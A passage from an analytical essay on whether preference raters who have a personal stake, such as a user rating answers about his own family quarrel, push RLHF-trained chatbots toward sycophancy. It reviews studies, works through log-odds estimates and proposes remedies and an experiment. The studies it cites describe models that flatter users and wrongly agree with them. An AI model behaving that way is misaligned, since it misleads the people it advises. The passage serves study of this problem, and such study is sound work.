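Even then, the man would know things about his sister that he didn't type. To rule out their influence, researchers could borrow the design of the lawsuit experiment. They would give every participant both people's accounts of a family quarrel and randomly assign each participant to play the brother, the sister or neither. All three groups would then choose between an answer that approves of the brother and an equally polite one that faults him. If the "brothers" picked the approving answer more often than the outsiders did, and the "sisters" less often, only their stake in the quarrel could explain the difference.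 Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined disputes already includes a group like the "brothers", but those participants had only an imaginary reputation to protect. Paying participants according to which answer won would make the stake more real.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole twice. They first asked for comments on what "the narrator" had done, then sent the identical text as if the user had written it about himself. Depending on the model, 28 to 46 per cent of the critical verdicts disappeared when the post was presented as the user's own, and changes in the other direction were much rarer.

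Their first version included a request for an evaluation and their second contained only the post, so a model may have dropped its criticism partly because nobody had asked for it. An experiment on raters should avoid this flaw by asking the same question in both roles and changing only whose quarrel it is.

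## How large the effect could be in a trained model

Nobody has measured how much a rater's stake changes real preference ratings, or how much it changes a chatbot trained on them. Any estimate has to come from studies of something else, and their figures differ widely.

| Finding | What the figure measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic ignorance (Vu and colleagues) | Fall in altruistic choices when people can avoid learning the consequences | 15.6 points |
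| Joke referees (Gneezy and colleagues) | Fall in how often the better joke wins when referees keep only the winner's bribe instead of both | 33 points (90% to 57%) |
| Diffused responsibility (Klockmann and colleagues) | Rise in selfish choices when dictators supply 1 per cent of an AI's training data instead of all of it | 14 points (66.0% to 80.3%) |
| Dataset margins (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | How much more often the preferred answer is the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one | 1.5 to 10.6 points |

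All four figures are in percentage points, but they measure different things, so an average of them would be meaningless. The joke referees came closest to doing a rater's job, but they could earn up to $5 for a single verdict. The experiment on diffused responsibility varied each dictator's share of the AI's training data, but every dictator had money at stake. The dataset margins come from real ratings, but they don't compare people with and without a stake, and they include warranted agreement with the user.

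Effects measured in percentage points also transfer poorly between settings. Someone who already makes the selfish choice 95 per cent of the time can't make it 14 points more often. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. If people choose something with probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50 per cent. Reward models use the same scale, because in the Bradley–Terry formula the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater picks the first.

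### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. They are based on the result on diffused responsibility because participants in that dictator game knew their choices would train an AI. They also depend on the untested assumption that having a personal stake shifts a rater's choices as much as sharing responsibility for the training shifted a dictator's.

In log-odds, the dictators' rise from 66.0 to 80.3 per cent is a rise from 0.66 to 1.40, a shift of about 0.74.

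Suppose raters with no stake, judging answers about quarrels like the one between the man and his sister, would pick the answer that takes the user's side 45 per cent of the time. Their log-odds of picking it are −0.20. Adding 0.74 for the stake gives 0.54, or 63 per cent. If every rater has the stake, the majority therefore switches from the franker answer to the flattering one.

If only some raters have the stake, the flattering answer's share rises by about 1.8 points for every 10 per cent of raters who do. The flattering answer becomes the majority choice once more than about 28 per cent of raters have the stake.

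These results depend heavily on a small experiment. The 14-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 26 points, or about 0.15 to 1.33 in log-odds. At the low end, raters with the stake would pick the flattering answer 49 per cent of the time, and the majority would not flip even if every rater had the stake. At the high end, they would pick it 76 per cent of the time, and the majority would flip if at least 16 per cent of raters had the stake.

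Comparisons like these may be a small part of a dataset. If they make up 5 per cent of it, and everyone who rates them has the stake, raters choose the self-favouring answer only 0.9 percentage points more often overall. An overall accuracy check would miss a change that small. The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models differed by nearly three percentage points just between contractors whose choices had been used to train them and other contractors.

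Companies usually test a reward model on choices they held back from training. The same raters made those choices, so the test could even favour the biased model. In these comparisons, a reward model that always picks the flattering answer matches 63 per cent of the raters' choices, while one that always picks the franker answer matches 37 per cent. Over the whole dataset, the biased model scores about 1.3 percentage points higher. If raters without a stake labelled the test instead, it would score only half a point lower than the other model.

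### When more raters help

Adding raters works well against independent errors. Suppose again that raters with no stake each have a 45 per cent chance of picking the flattering answer. If a company asks 25 of them, that answer wins a majority by luck about 31 per cent of the time. If it asks 1,001, this happens less than 0.1 per cent of the time. HH-RLHF has only one rater per prompt, but a reward model pools choices across many similar prompts, so luck matters less there too.

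If every rater has the shift of 0.74, the flattering answer wins the majority about 91 per cent of the time with 25 raters, and practically always with 1,001. Adding raters makes the wrong verdict more certain because each new rater has the same stake. People who rate answers about themselves share a liking for approval, and people paid per task share an interest in saving time, which favours the agreeable answer when it is quicker to accept.

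When raters have opposing stakes, their biases partly cancel. In the example of the tenant whose heating has been broken for a month, suppose that 45 per cent of raters with no stake would favour the answer that tells him to withhold rent. If the log-odds of picking that answer rise by 0.74 for tenants and fall by the same amount for landlords, 63 per cent of tenants and 28 per cent of landlords pick it. An evenly split panel picks it 46 per cent of the time, almost the same as raters with no stake. With four tenants for every landlord, the figure is 56 per cent.

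Representing both sides of an issue equally doesn't help when people on both sides want a chatbot to agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define rater bias as a preference for whatever stance the prompt expresses. They point out that this bias can favour agreement on prompts from opposite sides, so a reward model can learn that agreement is good even from a balanced dataset. For example, the brother and sister each vote for the answer that blames the other.

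Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, do a similar calculation for a different bias. They hypothesize that stressful or distressing work changes what raters prefer. If a share f of judgments shifts by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, regardless of how many judgments there are. In their illustrative example, a fifth of judgments shift by 15 points, which turns a 50–50 preference into 53–47.

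They also consider raters who work for the same firm under the same conditions, and whose judgments therefore resemble each other. For raters in groups of n with a correlation of ρ within each group, the number of raters has to be divided by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among real raters. The correlation wouldn't change the average shift, but it would make a three-point shift much harder to detect.

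### What optimisation does to a small tilt

A trained language model doesn't have to reproduce the split among its raters. RLHF maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the old model. If training found the perfect solution to that problem, then for any two answers

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

Suppose the old model wrote the flattering answer and the franker answer equally often, and the reward model fitted the raters in the worked example exactly. The table shows how often the new model would then write the flattering answer.

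| Penalty β | Raters without the stake | Raters with the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 99.5% |

The model matches its raters only when β is 1. A weaker penalty exaggerates any preference, including an honest one, so raters who slightly prefer frankness would produce a model that is nearly always frank. A modest bias does the most damage when it moves the raters' preference past 50%, because training then exaggerates a preference in the opposite direction. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the model ignores the minority's view altogether, "preference collapse", and proves that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

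The effect of a tilt also depends on the old model. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the shift from 50–50 to 53–47 changes the score difference by 0.12. With β at 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 3.3. A model that wrote the flattering answer half the time would then write it 77 per cent of the time, but one that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would only reach about 3 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the change is small wherever the old model almost always gave the same kind of answer.

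They also show that counting wins can give the wrong direction. Under gentle training, the direction depends on the log-odds that the agreeing answer beats the correcting one, averaged across pairs. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent in the tenth, where it is dangerous. It wins 54 per cent of all votes, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so gentle training would make the model agree slightly less. The margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in preference datasets count wins, so we can't tell from them which way a model trained on those datasets would move. Under harder training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

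Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average than those that corrected it.

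They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. So selecting strongly for the same kind of reward can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Their experiment shows how the scores affect the model's behaviour, but not whether the scores came from raters with something to gain.

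Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. They reason that such raters share the mistakes in their own prompts and honestly prefer answers that repeat them. A wish for approval would also lead these raters to favor sycophantic answers, so confirming the conjecture would not by itself show that raters were self-serving.

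Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced the three-point gap in wrongful agreement with rubrics emphasising values such as supportiveness. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped after 1,000. Some of that growth is ordinary learning, since a model needs time to pick up anything a reward favours. Rubrics for 20 values chosen at random, rather than for their risk, raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

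### What other training stages do

If human ratings were the main source of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when a model starts learning from preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for that rise in three small models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions, and flatters people who ask for personal advice.

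In nine comparisons, preference training raised sycophancy four times, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it four times, by an average of 3.6 points, and left it unchanged once. Most of the sycophancy was already present when the models had only learned to imitate example answers. The largest rise after that stage, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came while OLMo 3 was learning from tasks that a program can check, which involve no preferences.

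This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause the whole effect, but it is weaker evidence about the role of human raters. Much of the text these models imitated came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an influence from those models. A bias in human ratings could therefore reach a new model during the imitation stage, before its own preference training begins.

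The preferences often came from machines too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how OLMo 3 learned from pairs of answers. For about half of the pairs, the developers had a large model write the preferred answer and a much smaller one write the rejected answer, and nobody judged either. In the paper's tests, the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

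OLMo 3 abandoned 12 per cent of its correct answers before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on only the pairs from the large and small models, the figure was 35 per cent. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the figure fell to 0.6 per cent.

Yet the preferred answers did not look sycophantic. They agreed with the user about as often as the rejected ones, and when exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6 per cent of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made little difference. An audit that looked for preferred answers that flatter the user would have passed this dataset, and someone who saw only the finished model might have blamed human raters who were not involved.

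Blank and colleagues found that preference training more than doubled how often OLMo 3 yielded, while Yang and colleagues found that the rate rose by only 3.3 points, from an already high 60.5 per cent. The two studies used different questions and objections, which seems to matter a great deal. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two habits that studies often combine. Every model they tested already leaned towards a claim in the prompt before it was trained as an assistant. At that stage the models rarely dropped their own answers when the user objected, but they did so more often later in training.

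Even that distinction doesn't always hold. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through training and found that most did both things early on. Huang and Cai had written each model's first answer for it, which may have made the answer easier to abandon. Later training typically raised or lowered how often a model gave in to an opposing opinion by about 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

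The more useful finding for human feedback is that the questions a model gives way on were mostly determined in the later stages of training. Models that started from the same base but had different later training gave way on different questions, even when their average scores were similar. An average can therefore hide a change confined to one kind of question, as the accuracy check does in the worked example. To find out whether ratings have made a chatbot too kind to people who quarrel with their relatives, a company would have to test it on family quarrels.

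## Annotation designs that could reduce the bias

When the man who quarrelled with his sister votes on answers to his own question, he has something to gain, room to excuse himself and little reason to think his vote matters. A company could redesign the rating task to change any of these, or correct the data afterwards. Some of the designs come from real rating projects, and others only from experiments with money, lawsuits or simulated raters. No known study has tested any of them on chatbot raters who had a stake in the answers.

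### Removing the stake

The most direct remedy is to have a third-party rater decide which answer is better before the comparison enters a preference dataset. A user who asked for advice would still get it, but his wish for approval could no longer affect the vote. A contractor's wish to finish quickly still could, although golden questions, which have known answers, may help with that.

There is only weak evidence from real ratings that this would work. Community Alignment's paid raters, unlike Chatbot Arena's visitors, did not favour responses that agreed with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a representative group of raters may be better at rejecting undeserved approval. But the paid raters wrote many of their own prompts, so comparing them with Chatbot Arena's visitors does not compare strangers with users.

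A stranger may also misjudge what the user needs. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful AI-generated images were. One image came from a prompt that used a slur against Black people. Every Black rater labelled the image safe, and every other rater labelled it unsafe. The other raters may have reacted to the slur instead of the picture, or been cautious on other people's behalf. A company that asked only non-Black raters would have got the opposite of the Black raters' verdict.

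The user could judge whether a response answered the question he asked and got the facts about his family right, while the stranger judges who was at fault. This takes two ratings instead of one, and it shows a private quarrel to someone the user has never met. Deleting the names would not always protect him, because anyone who knows the family might recognise the story.

Another option is to have people judge before they know which side they are on, so that they can't favour their own. This should make them less selfish, whereas in the hidden-payoff game, not knowing what the other person would get gave people an excuse to be selfish. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* discusses this kind of deliberate ignorance as a remedy, with Rawls's veil of ignorance as one of its models.

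*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested how the veil affects people's choice of principle for an AI assistant, in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields ranging from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants thought they were people. The participant chose whether the assistant would follow a principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or one of helping the worst-off players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

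People who didn't know their field chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did in four of the five studies. Their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest studies, and higher still in two small studies with very uncertain estimates. The fifth study found no clear effect. Its participants saw the principles labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", so people may need to see a principle described in words before they think about fairness.

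Weidinger and colleagues then assigned each person a field again and asked which principle they would choose next time. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle of helping the worst-off when it would now disadvantage them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Part of this gap probably reflects who was in each group, since someone who knew they had a sparse field could choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest and would then have a reason to switch once they had a dense one. The second choice was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping a principle.

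This is evidence by analogy, because the participants chose a general rule for sharing trees and never compared two answers. The closest equivalent would be to ask people how a chatbot should treat users who are partly at fault, before any of them describes a quarrel. The man might well agree in advance that it should tell such users they are partly at fault. But general principles leave many particular choices open, as Buyl and colleagues found with a list of 21 principles.

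### Narrowing the excuse

Asking raters separate questions about kindness and accuracy would leave them less free to choose whichever meaning of "better" suits them. A rater could say that answer A was kinder, but he would still have to say which answer was right about who was at fault.

A single vote reveals little about which consideration decided it, even when the subject is values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the reasons people in PRISM gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Raters said that an answer fitted their values in only 11.4 per cent of the comments, and many comments included several reasons.

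In a real safety rating task, Wang and colleagues asked people separately how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. The score for others was also higher in all five ethnic groups. Raters who are asked only whether something is harmful have to decide for themselves whose harm counts, and that decision affects the score.

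The form didn't specify who the "others" were, so one rater may have pictured the general public and another a particular group. A form for the family quarrel should name the person, for example in a question about how each answer would affect the man's sister. These raters also had nothing to gain, so the study shows that separate questions collect more information but not that they make anyone less self-serving.

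In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, raters ranked the same four answers twice, once by personal preference and once by wider effects on the world. In the records on Hugging Face, 14 people ranked answers about whether people should stop eating beef. Eight gave the same ranking both times, and one of them pasted in the same explanation. Only one person changed favourites outright, from an answer that defended beef as part of people's heritage to a neutral one. This is a single question, and nobody's conduct was at issue. Still, the result suggests that many people will give the same ranking twice when both are on the same form, so it may be better to ask different people for each ranking.

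In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries also judged criteria instead of answers. They rated statements about what a good answer should do, from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). For a prompt from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued, one criterion was that the answer should warn him about the legal risks. Someone who likes approval might still agree that advice about a quarrel should consider the other person's side, and their rating would then record that agreement.

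In a later test with new answers, the answer that scored higher on these criteria matched an individual rater's preference a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria therefore capture part of what people want, but far from all of it. Some of them also contradict each other, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shortened lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

### When the criteria carry the bias

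Written criteria can make matters worse if they reward the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with a small language model is the clearest demonstration. They picked 20 values that sounded good but seemed likely to encourage flattery, and had another model, Claude Opus, write two sets of grading criteria for each, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

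A language model judge then applied the criteria during training. Models trained on the emphasising criteria wrongly agreed with users 39.88 per cent of the time, compared with 36.93 per cent for models trained on the opposite criteria. The gap of 2.95 points went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

The gap overstates the harm of adding such criteria to a neutral form. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed wrongly 37.89 per cent of the time. Emphasising the values raised that rate by about two points, and emphasising their opposites lowered it by about one. Since criteria for randomly chosen values had no such consistent effect, the harm probably came from particular wordings. A company could catch many of these by checking whether its criteria ever penalise a deserved correction. Rating answers for kindness is safe only if they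 are also rated for correctness, and the company then has to decide how much each rating counts.

### Making raters consider the other side

A company could show raters the sister's account before they vote, so that they can weigh her side. The evidence for this comes from the dictator game, where people chose more fairly when the other person's payoff was in plain view. It should help careless raters as well as self-serving ones. However, the sister isn't there to give her account, and a language model writing it for her would have to invent her reasons. Reading the account also takes time, and contractors who earn a fixed sum per task would skim it unless the company paid for the extra minutes.

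Raters could also list the weaknesses in their own position. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested this with 98 business students who bargained in pairs over the car and motorcycle lawsuit. After all the students had learned their roles and read the file, half of the pairs read a note saying that people often don't think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list theirs before bargaining.

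| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is not clearly different from zero, although with so few pairs it could plausibly be as large as $17,000. The note also told people that judges' awards tend to be worse for them than they expect, which was a hint about which way to adjust their predictions. But telling people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough. When the researchers did only that in earlier work, neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. People expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

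Evidence about lawyers is less encouraging. A guest post on the legal blog Disputing describes a study in which thinking about the weaknesses of a case did not make predictions more realistic. Mondaq's *Do Lawyers Experience Unconscious Bias in Evaluating Client Positions* reports that a researcher named Jeklic found lawyers' bias towards their own side hard to correct. The students had known their side for about half an hour, whereas a lawyer may have worked on a case for months. The man with the quarrel is more like the lawyer, because he has had years to form a view of his sister.

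Even so, the method is easy to try. Before he sees the two answers, the man would type two or three points in his sister's favour. This would take him only a minute or two, but that is a lot to ask of someone who came to a free website for quick advice. The people willing to do it may also be the ones who need it least, so if the step were optional, comparing their votes with everyone else's would be weak evidence of whether it works.

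### Making raters feel responsible

Dictator-game players in Frankfurt were less selfish when they alone trained an AI, so a company might try telling raters how much their choices count. But each rater's choices usually count for very little, and visitors to Chatbot Arena who learned how small their share was might feel freer to please themselves.

The company could give each vote more weight, for instance by having a small panel decide how its chatbot handles family quarrels. But dictators who shared the training with only one other person seemed to be as selfish as those who shared it with 99, so the panel might have to shrink to a single rater. No other ratings would then offset that person's mistakes and quirks. Telling dictators that the result would affect other people made no detectable difference to their selfishness either.

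Instructions can change ratings. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that simple briefings about an AI system's capabilities changed which behaviour people preferred. For example, someone who expects a car to steer perfectly may prefer a short road along a cliff, while someone who expects errors will prefer the long way round. The study's raters had no stake, however, and the briefings changed their beliefs about the system, which may be easier than changing how responsible they feel.

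Some companies already ask raters to explain their choices. Zhang and colleagues, for example, collected written explanations for Community Alignment. Having to explain a vote might make raters think harder about it, but Wu's experiment with swapped answers casts doubt on such explanations. It would be better to ask raters, before they vote, for the strongest reason to prefer the answer they don't favor, because they can't do this by defending the one they already want.

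A stern reminder about fairness could backfire. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis of strategic ignorance, warns in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and may encourage them to avoid information. Vu adds that this still needs systematic testing, and suggests making the ethical option the default instead. On a rating screen, that would mean showing everyone the sister's account without moralizing, and letting them close it.

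### Correcting the data afterwards

A company that has already collected millions of votes can still balance the data, though it's too late to redesign the form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often users were right, what kinds of claims they made and how open they were to correction, then adjusting the weight of each group before training.

Suppose users are right in 80 comparisons out of 100, and the answer that agrees with the user wins 60 per cent of the time when the user is right and 45 per cent when the user is wrong. That answer wins 57 per cent of all comparisons, so a reward model may simply learn to reward agreement. If both groups counted equally, the figure would fall to 52.5 per cent, and training would push the model harder to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement.

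Balancing does not correct biased votes within a group, though. On Chatbot Arena, the agreeable answer won more often than it lost when the user made an invalid moral claim, so giving those comparisons more weight would teach a model to agree even more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on balanced data, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust individual votes instead. They add a weight w to the Bradley–Terry formula:

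chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(a − b)))

Ordinary training keeps w at 1. In their version, a language model first estimates D, the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a vote with a 20 per cent chance of being biased gets a weight of 0.95, while a vote with an 80 per cent chance gets 0.05 and so has almost no effect on the scores.

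Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first thing they learn. They marked the biased answer as preferred three times in four. After ordinary training on these labels, a model answered correctly 1.8 per cent of the time, down from 42.4 per cent with no training. With the weights, it was right 67.6 per cent of the time.

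The improvement is large, but the labels were simulated and every question had a known best answer. The method also depends on a judge that can detect the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but barely changed for the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time.

Self-serving votes about family quarrels would be hard to detect, because an honest rater may also prefer the answer that takes the user's side. Suppose 60 of 100 raters honestly prefer answer A, but the judge suspects them all and halves the weight of their votes. The reward model would then score B higher, and the judge's opinion would replace the raters'. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

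*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no human votes. A language model reads a prompt, picks three other people affected by the situation, and writes ten possible answers. It then judges whether the user and each of those people would accept each answer. An answer that all four would accept counts as better than one that any of them would veto. When a user asked about having an AI write their reviews for an academic conference, the model picked the papers' authors, the person overseeing the reviews and the user's partner.

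Training on these judgments made models much less likely to flatter. In disputes where an online forum had blamed the person who posted, the models sided with that person 34.1 per cent of the time, down from 75.0 per cent. When the models were given the same dispute from each side in turn, they cleared both people 26.6 per cent of the time, down from 62.9 per cent.

The trained model also blamed innocent people more often in one of the tests. Ten answers and four points of view require 40 judgments for every prompt, which takes a lot of compute, although data made with a small model also worked for a model four times its size. The imagined sister may be a stereotype, since the model has no information about the real one. Because no human raters took part, the improvement doesn't show whether self-serving votes caused the flattery.

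### An experiment that would measure the effect

Researchers could measure how much a stake matters by giving one to randomly chosen raters and having all raters judge the same answers. The 1,591 forum disputes that Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o retell would suit this, because each is retold from the point of view of the person the forum found at fault. The retold version would serve as the user's prompt, and raters would also see the original post so that they had both sides. Each prompt would come with two equally polite answers of similar length, one that sides with the user and one that finds the user at fault.

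Each rater would judge 20 disputes. Before reading anything, half of the raters would learn that they represent the users and will earn $2 if they chose the answer siding with the user in one dispute drawn at random. They would learn this first because a stake has less influence on people who discover it after they have judged. The other raters would get a fixed $1, roughly what the first group would earn on average. *Self-Deception Can Guide Financial Advice* (Kish, 2020) describes a similar control group, in which advisers earned the same fee whatever they recommended.

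Half of each group would get vague instructions to pick the better answer. The other half would get precise instructions to pick the answer that more accurately describes who was at fault, ignoring its tone. If the stake affects choices less under the precise instructions, people probably need an excuse, such as vague instructions, to choose in their own favor.

Suppose raters with no stake pick the answer that sides with the user 45 per cent of the time, and a stake raises this to 50 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs

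(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 independent votes

Votes by the same person aren't independent, since some people are more forgiving than others. If the correlation between one rater's votes is 0.1, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many votes, or about 4,520. At 20 votes per rater, that takes 226 raters per group, or about 900 across all four. A correlation of 0.3 would more than double these numbers, so the researchers should measure it in a pilot study first.

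Testing whether the stake's effect is five points larger under vague instructions than under precise ones would require twice as many people, about 1,800. If each dispute takes three minutes, each person would work for an hour. At $15 an hour, total wages would be roughly $27,000, before bonuses and fees.

With 1,500 disputes, each pair of answers would get about six votes from each group. The researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's votes, leaving out the same 300 disputes each time, and compare how the four models score the answers to those 300. If the reward models learn the votes accurately, a five-point difference in votes should change the score gap between the two answers by about 0.20. Further training with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) would magnify that difference. If the old model wrote both kinds of answer equally often, the new model would side with the user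 12 per cent of the time after learning from raters with no stake, and 50 per cent after learning from raters with one.

The result could be too high or too low for real users, because a $2 bonus differs from hearing that you treated your sister well. The same set-up could also test the remedies. About 150 more raters with a stake and vague instructions could be required to list the strongest points against the user before voting. That would be enough to show whether the list lowers the share of votes for the user's side by five percentage points.
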